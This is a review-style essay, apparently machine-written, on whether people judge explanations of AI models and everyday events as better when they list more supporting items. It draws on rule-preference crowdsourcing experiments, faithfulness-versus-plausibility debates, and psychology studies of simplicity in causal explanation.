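# Do people prefer explanations that list more supporting evidence? The effect of quantity on human judgements of model explanations

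## What does it mean to prefer an explanation for the amount of evidence it lists?

An explanation method produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Researchers often compare such methods by showing people two explanations and asking which is better. For example, two models might both classify a mushroom as edible, one because it smells of anise and the other because it meets four conditions: it has broad gills, a stalk that is smooth above the ring, one ring, and a brown spore print. If each rule is right about every mushroom that meets its conditions, the longer rule gives no more certainty that this mushroom is edible, but people may still find it the better explanation.

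Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, showed crowdworkers pairs like this one. They suspected that, other things being equal, a longer explanation can be more convincing than a shorter one, and they found this preference in two of the four domains they tested. Machine learning designers, by contrast, tend to favour short rules because these are less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, and they often assume that short rules are also easier to interpret.

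The claim, which extends beyond rules, is that when explanations are of similar quality, people choose the one with more supporting items. A supporting item is one countable piece of an explanation offered in favour of the conclusion. A quantity effect is a change in how people judge an explanation caused by the number of these items rather than their quality.

### What counts as an item

The conditions in a rule are easy to count, but other explanations have less clearly defined parts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three forms used for language models. Highlights mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the output, free text gives reasons in ordinary sentences, and chains of thought are the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues,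 2022) includes a form from question answering, in which a system selects whole sentences from its source material as supporting facts. Models for tabular data often come with feature lists, and AI answers based on web search come with citations.

| Form | What the reader sees | One supporting item |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Input features, each with a score for its influence on the output | A feature whose score favours the output |
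| Rule | Conditions joined by "and", then a class | A condition |
| Extracted text | Highlighted words or selected sentences | A highlighted stretch of text, or a sentence |
| Free text, including chains of thought | Reasons in prose | A distinct reason or fact, however many sentences it takes |
| Cited sources | References attached to an answer | A citation |

The size of an item is partly the designer's choice. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) split a long input into sentences, phrases or words before scoring each part, so the same passage can appear as one highlighted sentence or several highlighted phrases. They asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which level of detail they preferred. About 56 per cent chose the finer pieces and 44 per cent chose whole sentences, a difference that could be due to chance.

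The amount of evidence in an explanation also depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and note that an expert may treat a collection of diseases as one chunk, "neurological disorder". They also ask whether people can handle different kinds of chunk in similar quantities, since a prototype (a complete example case) can hold far more information than a feature.

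Items of evidence also differ in how they combine. Schuff and colleagues illustrate supporting facts with a question about the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. One fact places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, and another gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 square kilometres. Neither fact answers the question alone, but together they make one argument. Reports from two witnesses who independently saw the same car are also two items, but each would be evidence without the other. A researcher who counts two items in both cases treats a step in an argument as an additional reason.

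### Items, words, causes and sources

"Longer" and "more evidence" can refer to the number of items, words, causes or sources. In principle, any of these can easily change without the others. For example, someone could pad the anise rule with a paragraph on what anise smells like, and it would still contain one item.

Causes need separate treatment because evidence for a conclusion is often not a cause of it. A brown spore print helps a person recognise an edible mushroom but does not make it edible. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a fever, a cough and a rash has three items of evidence and one cause. The number of sources can also differ from the number of items of evidence, since ten citations can lead back to one press release and one report can supply ten facts. In the Ghanzi example, both facts come from Wikipedia, so there is one source if one counts publishers and two if one counts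 articles.

In real data, explanations that list more facts also tend to be longer. Schuff and colleagues collected automatic scores and human ratings for 15 question-answering systems and ran a factor analysis, a technique that groups measurements which rise and fall together. The number of facts and the number of words formed their own group, and each had a correlation of 0.95 with the underlying factor. If people had favoured the systems that listed more facts, it would have been impossible to tell from those data whether they liked the facts or the length. Length would then be a confound, a property that varies with the one under study so that their effects can't be separated. The sample was small, and five of the systems were artificial, including one that returned every available sentence. This may have strengthened the link, though it is hard to add facts to any explanation without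 adding words.

### Plausibility and its neighbours

A vote for the four-condition rule could express several different judgements. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three properties and define each as a comparison between two models:

- A model is more *comprehensible* than another if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases.
- It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes.
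- It is more *plausible* if a user is more likely to accept it, in the sense of finding it satisfactory or right.

Their examples are two simple models of the weather. One predicts that the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but doesn't fit anything people know about weather. The other predicts that tomorrow will be about as warm as today. It is also easy to apply and fits experience, but it may not satisfy anyone as an explanation of a forecast.

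Comprehensibility and plausibility can therefore favour different rules. A person who has to check a mushroom's gills, stalk, ring and spore print has more chances to make a mistake than one who only has to smell for anise. Evidence that people apply short rules more accurately is compatible with evidence that they find long rules more convincing, although the literature describes both kinds of result as "interpretability".

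According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers measure plausibility either by checking how closely a model's highlights resemble highlights made by people or by asking people directly. Only direct questions can show which of two explanations someone prefers. Definitions of plausibility also vary. Sun describes a plausible explanation as one that appears coherent and understandable, which is closer to comprehensibility than Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition is.

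Unlike these properties, which all concern the reader, faithfulness concerns the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. With the mushroom rules the issue hardly arises, because the rule is the model, and anyone who applies it gets the model's output. But suppose that a neural network classifies the mushroom by odour alone, and a separate explanation method gives the broad gills, smooth stalk, single ring and brown spore print as the reasons. Everything on the list is true of the mushroom, and together the four properties are a reliable sign that it is edible, so a reader may accept the list without hesitation. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because different gills would leave the network's output unchanged, while a different odour could reverse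 it.

Schuff and colleagues show that the two properties are independent by swapping the model being explained. In the mushroom example, suppose we replace the network with one that does rely on the four listed features. The same list is now faithful, but a reader who sees only the list has no reason to judge it differently.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations measures plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They offer no experimental evidence for this, but their argument is strong when people can only look at the explanation. Researchers who can also intervene can, for example, delete the highlighted words and check whether the output changes, though even these tests remain unsettled. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own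 outputs are plausible by default and that the field has no agreed measure of their faithfulness. Two years later, Sun's thesis still devotes a chapter to whether existing measures for chains of thought are reliable.

In practice, people do fall back on what seems right to them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that when explanation methods gave conflicting results, 32 per cent of practitioners cited a better match with their intuition as a reason for their choice. People do not always find the longer list more intuitive. One participant objected that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification".

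### From votes to a ranking

In the simplest preference study, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call binary forced choice, a person sees two explanations and has to pick the better one. Each choice is recorded as one pairwise preference. Researchers select some inputs, run each explanation method on the model's outputs for them, and show the resulting explanations in pairs, with the methods' names hidden and the order randomised.

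Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran such a study with news articles and their machine-written summaries. Participants saw two copies of an article, one highlighted by "Algorithm L" and the other by "Algorithm R". They chose which algorithm better explained how the language model had generated the summary and which they preferred, and could also answer that the two were identical. Fürnkranz and colleagues offered five options, from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other, and told participants they did not need to check whether the rules were correct.

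Votes can measure something other than what the question asks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked about the model's workings, but acknowledge that the answers reflect how faithful an explanation seems to people, not how faithful it is. Their participants rated one variant of the method above another on this question, although the automated tests had not shown that advantage.

A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark on which people vote between browser games built by AI agents, counts a tie as half a win for each side. In one comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 54.5 per cent of participants chose one variant, 35.2 per cent chose the other and 10.2 per cent saw no difference. The leading variant's win rate is about 60 per cent if ties count as half a win and about 61 per cent if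 they are excluded.

With only two methods, the win rate is enough to rank them. With more, a method can have a high win rate because it faced weak opponents, so researchers usually fit a statistical model that estimates every method's strength from all the votes at once. *RSI Arena* (2026) rates AI models in this way. On its scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64 per cent of the votes between them if their answers do not differ in style. The resulting ranking can seem more certain than the votes justify. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked three explanation methods, but only the top and bottom ones differed reliably.

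### What "similar quality" has to mean

A win rate does not show whether voters saw better reasons or merely more of them. To find out, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the votes. If they define the better explanation as the one people choose, then any longer explanation that wins counts as better, which rules out a quantity effect by definition.

Whether two explanations count as equally good depends on the measure. One of the film rules in the study by Fürnkranz and colleagues predicts a bad rating for every English-language film and is right in 518 of 995 cases. Another adds the condition that the film came out in 2010 and is right in 29 of 55. Someone who matches explanations on accuracy alone would call this a fair comparison, since the rules are 52 and 53 per cent accurate, but a statistician might disagree because the shorter rule covers 18 times as many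 films. When explanations describe a separate model, they must also be equally faithful to it. If a network used four properties, a list of all four is a fuller report than a list of one.

Quality can also refer to each item of evidence or to the explanation as a whole. Four independent, equally reliable witnesses support a conclusion more strongly than any one of them, so preferring the four would not be an error, even though no single statement is better than another. In the mushroom pair, the explanations are equal as wholes if both rules are always right, because they then support the conclusion equally well, whatever each condition would contribute alone. A clean test of the claim varies the number of items while keeping their combined support the same.

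Even the mushroom pair does not isolate the effect of length, because the two rules have no condition in common. A person who picks the longer rule may distrust smell as a guide to mushrooms, or may be impressed by spore prints, and might have made the same choice if the spore print had been the only condition. Separating these possibilities requires many pairs, in which the difference in length varies and the longer rule does not always have the more impressive conditions.

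## Do people choose the longer of two model explanations?

Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 158 pairs of short and long rules, including the pair about edible mushrooms. The other rules predicted a country's rate of traffic accidents, a city's quality of living, or whether a film had good or bad ratings. The researchers chose subjects where most people can understand a rule but can't tell whether it is true, so participants would have to judge by what seemed convincing.

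### How the researchers paired the rules

The researchers used two learning algorithms. The first searched the data for rules whose combined conditions predicted an outcome correctly at least half of the time. The researchers then paired rules that correctly predicted at least one of the same cases. Most of these rules were right about every case they covered, though the film rules were less accurate and varied more. The second algorithm started from a single example and learned two rules for it. It learned one with a standard scoring formula, which favours conditions that quickly exclude counterexamples and tends to produce short rules. It learned the other with an inverted version, which favours conditions that keep as many correct cases as possible and tends to produce long rules.

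The two formulas can produce very different rules from the same data. With the standard formula, the algorithm learned that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous, a rule that covers 2,160 mushrooms in the data without error. With the inverted formula, it learned that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, one ring and a stalk that is silky above the ring. That rule covers 2,192 mushrooms, also without error, so the usual measures of rule quality barely distinguish the two.

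The researchers recruited workers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, and paid them seven cents per judgement. Workers first took a quiz in which the two rules in each pair had the same conditions in a different order, so the right answer was to have no preference. Only those who got at least 70 per cent of the test questions right went on to judge the real pairs.

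In the first experiment, participants gave 1,002 judgements, about five for each pair but 25 for each of the ten mushroom pairs. The researchers scored the five possible answers from −2 to +2 and compared the scores with the difference in length between the two rules. Their main statistic was Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is close to 1 if people consistently preferred the longer rule, and more strongly when the difference in length was greater. It is close to −1 if they favoured the shorter rule in the same way, and close to 0 if length and preference were unrelated.

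| Domain | Rule pairs | Judgements | Correlation between length and preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |

People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and cities, while length made no detectable difference for traffic or films. The traffic domain had the most pairs and judgements, so a correlation as large as the one for mushrooms would have been easy to detect there. People did not reliably prefer the shorter rule in any domain, which counts against the assumption that short rules are more convincing.

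The evidence for a general preference for length is weaker. The largest correlation comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treats each of the 250 judgements as a separate data point. Twenty-five people who judge the same pair all see the same spore print, so their answers are good evidence about that pair but little evidence about other mushroom rules. A correlation of 0.37 also doesn't measure how often people chose the longer rule, and many could have chosen the shorter one. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the preference weak and limited to some domains.

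### A test on the word "and"

Some of the preference may come from misreading the word "and". In ordinary speech, someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. A person who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule cover more mushrooms, when it actually excludes some. Psychologists have proposed the same misreading as a cause of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two claims to be more probable than one of the claims alone.

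In their second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed the same pairs of rules to workers who had also answered test questions about the word "and". In each question, one of the two rules contained conditions that could not both be true, and workers had to prefer the other rule. The share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for the city rules and from 13 to 44 per cent for the mushroom rules.

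Among those who passed, the correlation for cities fell from 0.20 to −0.03, so the preference for longer rules disappeared. For mushrooms it fell from 0.37 to 0.28 but remained statistically significant. The researchers conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference but not all of it.

The result for cities supports that conclusion, but the harder quiz probably removed careless workers as well as those who misread "and", and careless workers may be more inclined to pick whichever rule looks more substantial. The drop for mushrooms is small enough to be due to chance. If misreading "and" explains much of the preference for longer rules, the finding may also not carry over to other kinds of explanation, such as feature lists and citations, which don't depend on the reader understanding that every condition has to hold at once.

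### One good condition

A longer rule has more chances to include a condition that a reader finds impressive. In their fourth experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues asked workers to rate the parts of the rules separately. In all four domains, workers judged how strongly a single condition, such as a film having won or been nominated for an Academy Award, pointed to one outcome or the other. For mushrooms and traffic, they also rated the relevance of whole attributes, such as the shape of a mushroom's cap, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then checked whether people in the first experiment had favoured the rule with the higher average rating, or the one whose best condition had the higher rating.

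For cities, preference correlated more strongly with the average relevance of a rule's conditions (0.29) and the relevance of its most relevant condition (0.31) than with length. For mushrooms, the correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant condition but −0.11 for the average. People also favoured rules whose conditions were more relevant in the film domain, but not in the traffic domain. One traffic rule predicted a low risk of accidents for "States And Territories Established In 2006" that are also "Serbo-Croatian-Speaking Countries". Such conditions may correlate with fewer accidents in the data, but they don't look like causes, and adding a second does little to make the first more convincing.

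The mushroom figures fit the idea that people judge a rule by its best condition. Adding three dull conditions to a striking one lowers the average relevance but not the maximum. If people judge rules this way, they would tend to prefer long rules because those are more likely to contain a striking condition, which would be an effect of quality rather than quantity. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared preference with length and with relevance separately, so their results don't show how much of the preference for length would remain between rules whose best conditions were equally striking.

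There were also few attribute ratings. The researchers had 92 ratings of mushroom attributes from 31 workers and 35 ratings of traffic attributes from six, after excluding about two thirds of the workers in these tasks for giving justifications of fewer than 11 characters.

Their fifth experiment tested whether people favour a rule when they recognise something in it. They estimated recognition using the PageRank of the Wikipedia article on each condition, which measures how central the article is in a network of links. For cities, countries and films, they found no statistically significant correlation between PageRank and preference, and the mushroom conditions had no matching articles. The result is weak evidence against the idea, because PageRank is only a rough guide to whether a particular worker has heard of an article's subject.

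### When people see the accuracy figures

In the first two experiments, the workers saw only the rules. Software often also shows each rule's confidence, which is the share of matching cases it gets right, and its support, which depends on how many cases the rule is based on. Each added condition narrows a rule to fewer cases, which it can then fit more closely. Longer rules therefore tend to have higher confidence and lower support.

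In their third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added each rule's confidence (how often it is right) and support (how many films it rests on) to the 32 pairs of film rules. Without these figures, workers' preferences had been unrelated to either quantity. With them, preference correlated significantly with confidence (0.24) but not with support (−0.08). Workers tended to prefer rules that were right more often, but not rules that rested on more films, although more films make the confidence figure more reliable.

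The experiment did not measure the effect of length itself, but it does show another reason people might choose longer rules. If an interface displays confidence prominently, users may choose the longer rule because its confidence percentage is slightly higher, whatever they think of its conditions.

The participants in all five experiments were crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the subjects, and the results varied too much between the four domains to show what is typical. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no expert users and call for replications in other domains.

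### Earlier evidence from doctors and students

Doctors had complained about short explanations long before these experiments. In *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, Kononenko reviews systems that learn to diagnose patients from medical records. One kind, the decision tree, works through a series of questions about the patient. Designers prune these trees to help them generalise, leaving only a few highly informative facts on the path to each diagnosis. Kononenko reports that doctors often felt these trees described the diagnoses very poorly.

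The doctors were happier with the naive Bayesian classifier, which treats each fact about the patient as separate evidence and adds it all up. The semi-naive Bayesian classifier is a variant that can combine facts that depend on each other into one entry. In one example, it predicts that a patient with a broken hip will recover without complications. Its explanation is a table of 15 weighted entries, two of which each combine a pair of facts. The patient's general health before the injury counts 0.52 bits in favour of the prediction, the use of preventive antibiotics counts 0.32 bits against it, and the absence of other injuries is listed despite having zero weight. Doctors rated this format very highly and said that they also reach a diagnosis by adding up the evidence for and against it.

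Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 paper in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. They also describe a 2003 study in which researchers added "supporting factors" to medical rules. These were attributes that differed between the groups of patients but were not part of the original rule. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with them.

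These reports add the views of experts, whom the crowdsourcing experiments lacked, but they are informal. Kononenko refers to long discussions with physicians but doesn't say how many preferred each format. Besides being longer than the tree, the table includes evidence against the prediction, gives a weight for every entry, and comes from a type of classifier that was more accurate on medical data. Doctors may have liked the weighing of evidence more than the number of entries.

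A more controlled study, by Allahyari and Lavesson in 2011, had mixed results. As Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise it, 100 students compared pairs of decision trees and rule sets and said which was more understandable. They favoured the larger models for labour agreements, a topic they were expected to know something about, and the smaller ones for choosing contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help people who can connect them to what they already know but burden people who can't. This is only a reasonable guess, because the study covered just two topics, which differ in many other ways. The study also measured how understandable the students found the models, not how plausible.

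### Where more detail stops helping

If people simply preferred more items, the longest version of an explanation should always win. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested this with a system that reasons by formal logic about the weather and about ships at sea. It might conclude, for example, that there will be fog or that a vessel is fishing illegally. The full record of its reasoning is long, so the researchers wrote three procedures to shorten it:

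- One removes restated facts and trivial logical steps.
- Another removes the general rules that connect facts to conclusions.
- The third removes background knowledge.

They produced explanations with more or fewer causes by combining these procedures in different ways. Every cause had contributed to the system's reasoning, so longer explanations also described that reasoning more fully.

The researchers analysed answers from 111 crowdworkers. Each saw six pairs of explanations side by side and rated both on whether they were understandable, sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. The crowdworkers generally rated the more complex explanation higher. But the researchers found no reliable difference on any of the five questions between the complete record and a version that left out only the restatements and trivial steps. About 65 per cent of the people who saw this pair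 said the longer version added no helpful information, and many called it repetitive.

Background knowledge could be just as unhelpful. One explanation of a heatwave prediction included the statement that 35 degrees Celsius is greater than 24 and 25 degrees. About three quarters of the people who compared explanations with and without such knowledge said it added nothing useful. Participants appreciated it in other scenarios. One who read about thunderstorm asthma, for instance, found that the humidity level helped them understand the prediction. Participants also valued the general rules, which the system printed as footnotes, because they connected facts that otherwise seemed unrelated.

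Five people with a defence background gave similar answers. One pointed out that illegal fishing, as technically defined, need not involve any fish, so the conclusion made little sense without the footnote that explained this.

Blom and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that the kind of item matters, and weaker evidence about the number. Each procedure removed a whole category of information, so the versions never differed in number alone. The more complex explanation always came second, and after rating each pair, participants had to say whether it contained helpful information that the first lacked. From the second pair onwards they knew this question was coming, which may have led them to look for merit in the additions. The researchers did check separately, with 35 people, that the order of the explanations made no difference. They also used a significance threshold of 0.1, more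 lenient than the usual 0.05.

In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) found a similar limit for text length. Participants chose a route with the help of an AI recommendation, which came with a Japanese explanation of 50, 100, 300 or 1,000 characters. They accepted the recommendation more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ between 100, 300 and 1,000. Length did not affect their trust in the AI.

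The researchers put the threshold at 100 characters, or about 50 English words. But they report a gain over the shortest version only for 300 and 1,000 characters, so the effect could level off anywhere between 50 and 300. They varied the length of the text without counting the reasons in it, and they measured whether people followed the advice, which may differ from whether they liked the explanation. Still, a text of 1,000 characters has room for many more reasons than one of 100, and the extra text produced no further gain.

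Other studies of detail have had mixed results. *Why should I trust you?*, by Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, reports two experiments on AI recommendations for consumers, in which more detailed explanations increased people's sense of understanding and assurance. The benefit to understanding was smaller when people could request the explanation instead of receiving it automatically. Singh (2023), in *How do different explanation presentation strategies of feature and data attribution techniques*, interviewed 20 students about explanations from automated fact-checkers. They preferred simple explanations, although she had expected them to appreciate all the available detail as long as it was well structured. An earlier fact-checking study by Lim and Perrault, which Singh cites, had found a preference for highly detailed explanations. Singh's study is a bachelor's thesis with a small sample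 from one university, so it can't settle the disagreement. The researchers in these studies did not add reasons one at a time, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of the number of supporting items.

### Full and selective explanations of an agent's actions

People who give explanations often list everything unless someone asks them to be brief. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues asked students to play a robot in a disaster area and explain its route to a teammate who had an outdated map. In one group of 12, most explanations marked every difference between the two maps, including those that didn't affect the route. A second group of ten was told to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave only the differences needed to show that the route was the best one. The lists were short and there was no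 time limit, so listing everything took the first group little effort. The experiment also looked at the explanations people give, which may differ from the ones they want to receive.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, put the choice to the people who receive explanations. BDI agents are programs designed around beliefs, desires and intentions. In one of his examples, an agent picks up its own staff card in order to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full explanation of why it did so has six parts:

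- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's. It needs only two of the six parts: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

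Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. At the end, they compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive explanation in the first two scenarios, the full one in the next two, and had no reliable preference in the last two. The full explanation always came first on the page, but a constant advantage for one position could not make the preference reverse between scenarios.

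In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, a robot had turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had not tossed the pancake in the air instead, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to be turned. Winikoff suggests, but did not test, that readers who had never expected a toss would have wanted that fact and had little use for the rest. If he is right, people chose the longer explanation because it contained the one fact they wanted.

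A preference for the longer explanation is also a poor guide to how it will affect a user's confidence in the system. Before making these comparisons, participants had gone through the scenarios in three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Those with contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those with full ones. On a five-point scale, the median was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In the two scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, participants who had received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who had received no explanation.

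### Length and understanding

It would be reasonable to prefer longer explanations if people couldn't tell from short ones what the model had concluded. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested understanding rather than preference. They built a model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative and can highlight any chosen share of the text as its rationale. Crowdworkers saw only the highlighted words, between 10 and 50 per cent of the review, and had to guess the model's verdict. Because any extra words make guessing easier, the researchers also showed randomly selected passages of the same lengths.

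When shown 10 per cent of the text, people guessed correctly 61 per cent of the time from the model's rationale and 63 per cent from random words, so the shortest rationales were no more helpful than random words. Accuracy rose with longer rationales, which did better than random text of the same length, and began to level off when they reached about 40 per cent of the text. Most earlier studies of the same reviews had used rationales of 10 to 30 per cent of the text.

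Shen and colleagues used one model and one set of reviews, and included only reviews that the model had classified correctly. Within those limits, someone who preferred a 40 per cent rationale to a 10 per cent one would have been choosing the more informative explanation.

Length can also make a model harder to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people who worked with larger models answered questions about them less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. Those participants had to apply a whole model, so additional material was more of a burden for them than for the readers of the film reviews, who only had to recognise an opinion.

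## In everyday explanations, do people prefer more causes or fewer?

Psychologists have also studied explanations that don't involve a model, asking whether people prefer to explain an event with more causes or fewer. Most of the older research suggests that people prefer fewer, which seems at odds with their preference for longer rules about mushrooms and cities. Since 2017, however, several experiments have found that people prefer more causes.

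### One disease or two

Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) told people that a woman named Cheryl was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They offered two explanations: she was pregnant, or she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. People rated pregnancy as the better and more probable explanation. But pregnancy may simply be more likely than three separate problems at once. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that the participants' estimates implied this for every case in the study.

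Lombrozo used invented diseases so that students wouldn't already know how common they were. An alien called Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Students chose the most satisfying explanation from six options: each disease alone and each pair. When they were told nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose Tritchet's syndrome.

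Only 17 per cent of these students said they chose the one-disease explanation because it was simpler. 39 per cent said that one disease was enough to explain both symptoms, and another 39 per cent said that an alien was more likely to have one disease than two. The last reason is good if the diseases are about equally rare, so the result doesn't show that people value simplicity for its own sake.

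In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had Tritchet's syndrome, 268 had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection. If Morad's disease and Humel infections occur independently, about 100 aliens have both, so that combination is twice as likely as Tritchet's syndrome. In a third experiment, 108 students saw individual aliens' test results on a screen instead of reading the totals.

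| Probability of the single disease, relative to the pair | Chose the single disease (totals on paper) | Chose the single disease (cases on screen) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as high | 94% | 96% |
| Slightly lower (9 to 10) | 89% | 59% |
| Half as high | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as high | 39% | 41% |

The students took the numbers into account, but many still chose the single disease when it was much less likely than two. Lombrozo estimates that students in the paper version chose as if they had first thought one disease about four times as likely as two, then adjusted sensibly for the numbers. The estimate is rough (plausibly 2.3 to 6) because only 18 students saw each set of numbers. In the screen version, the factor was about two.

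The preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo made the comparison explicit. In a fourth experiment, she told students that 73 aliens had both of the diseases that cause one symptom each, while 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent at the same odds in the second experiment, where students had to work out for themselves how many aliens had both diseases. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports a similar pattern in experiments with 2,820 people, whose preference for simple causes often shrank or reversed once they had statistics about the causes.

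### Causes that explain other causes

The number of causes in an explanation depends on which ones are counted. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. One explanation treats the insomnia and poor appetite as unrelated, while another says that depression caused both. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but leaves only one, the depression, unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, use "node simplicity" to mean having fewer causes in total and "root simplicity" to mean having fewer unexplained causes.

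They tested the two measures with more alien diseases and 36 participants. In one condition, the diseases were related as in Billy's case, and 83 per cent chose the explanation with three diseases over the one with two. In the other condition, one disease could lead to a second, which caused the symptoms. Both explanations then had one unexplained cause, and people had no reliable preference, with 44 per cent choosing the explanation with two diseases over the one with a single disease. If people simply wanted as few causes as possible, they would have favoured the explanation with fewer diseases in both conditions.

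Participants might have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together unless a third causes them. In a second experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed 291 people how often the diseases occurred together. People still chose the explanation with one root cause more often than these frequencies warranted. About half the people who signed up for each experiment failed reading checks, so the results describe unusually attentive readers. A preference for simplicity can lead such readers to choose the longer list of causes if the extra cause produces the others.

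### Answers from Reddit

In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer contrast the alien task with a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues, which used questions that people really ask. Zemla's team took 24 answers to eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for plain explanations. Each of 235 participants read one answer and rated how good an explanation it was. The team also drew a diagram of the causes in each answer and counted the root causes.

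People gave higher ratings to answers with more root causes (a correlation of 0.64) and to answers with more words (0.60). Each relationship held when the researchers controlled for the other. When they also controlled for how well written people found the answers, word count no longer predicted the ratings, and the result for root causes fell just short of statistical significance. People's ratings of how credible and relevant the evidence was did not reliably predict an answer's quality, although 24 answers are too few to rule out a connection.

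Because real answers differ in many ways, Zemla and colleagues then wrote their own. For each of six questions, they wrote two explanations with different causes, A and B, and a third, AB, that joined the two. One question was why China's population was still growing despite the one-child policy. Explanation A was that ethnic minorities and rural populations were exempt, and explanation B was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines.

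Ninety people each read one version for every question, and 75 of them gave higher average ratings to the AB explanations than to the others. AB scored higher than A and B taken together for all six questions, but reliably higher than the better of the two for only three.

The experiment provides good evidence that people like fuller explanations, but it can't show that the number of causes was the reason. AB was always longer than A or B, and participants rated it as more detailed. No version gave the causes from both A and B in as few words as A, or made A as long as AB without adding causes.

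At least one of the added causes was also wrong. Zemla and colleagues note that an explanation attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, although the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. They suggest that people who aren't asked whether a cause is real may assume that it is.

This helps to explain the contrast with the alien diseases. Lombrozo's students had to choose between rival explanations of which diseases Treda had, whereas explanations A and B can both be true. Her students could also have added an unnecessary disease by choosing Tritchet's syndrome together with Morad's disease. In her later experiments, a few people chose something other than the single disease or the sensible pair, but judging by their written reasons, they had meant something else.

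Zemla and colleagues propose that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable. Tritchet's syndrome always produces both symptoms, so a second disease would have explained nothing more. But an exemption for minorities doesn't guarantee that a country's population will grow, so further causes could improve that explanation.

### When another cause helps

Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, gave 544 adults one simple and one complex explanation, and compared different arrangements of causes. The preference for a single cause was strongest when there were two separate effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when the alternative was two causes that together produce one effect, as when a gas leak and a spark start a fire. It reversed when either cause would have been enough by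 itself, as when a lawn is wet because it rained and someone also ran the sprinkler.

These preferences partly reflected guesses about probability. When Liquin and Lombrozo specified how common and how reliable the causes were, and matched the two explanations on both, the preference for one cause weakened and the preference for two sometimes reversed.

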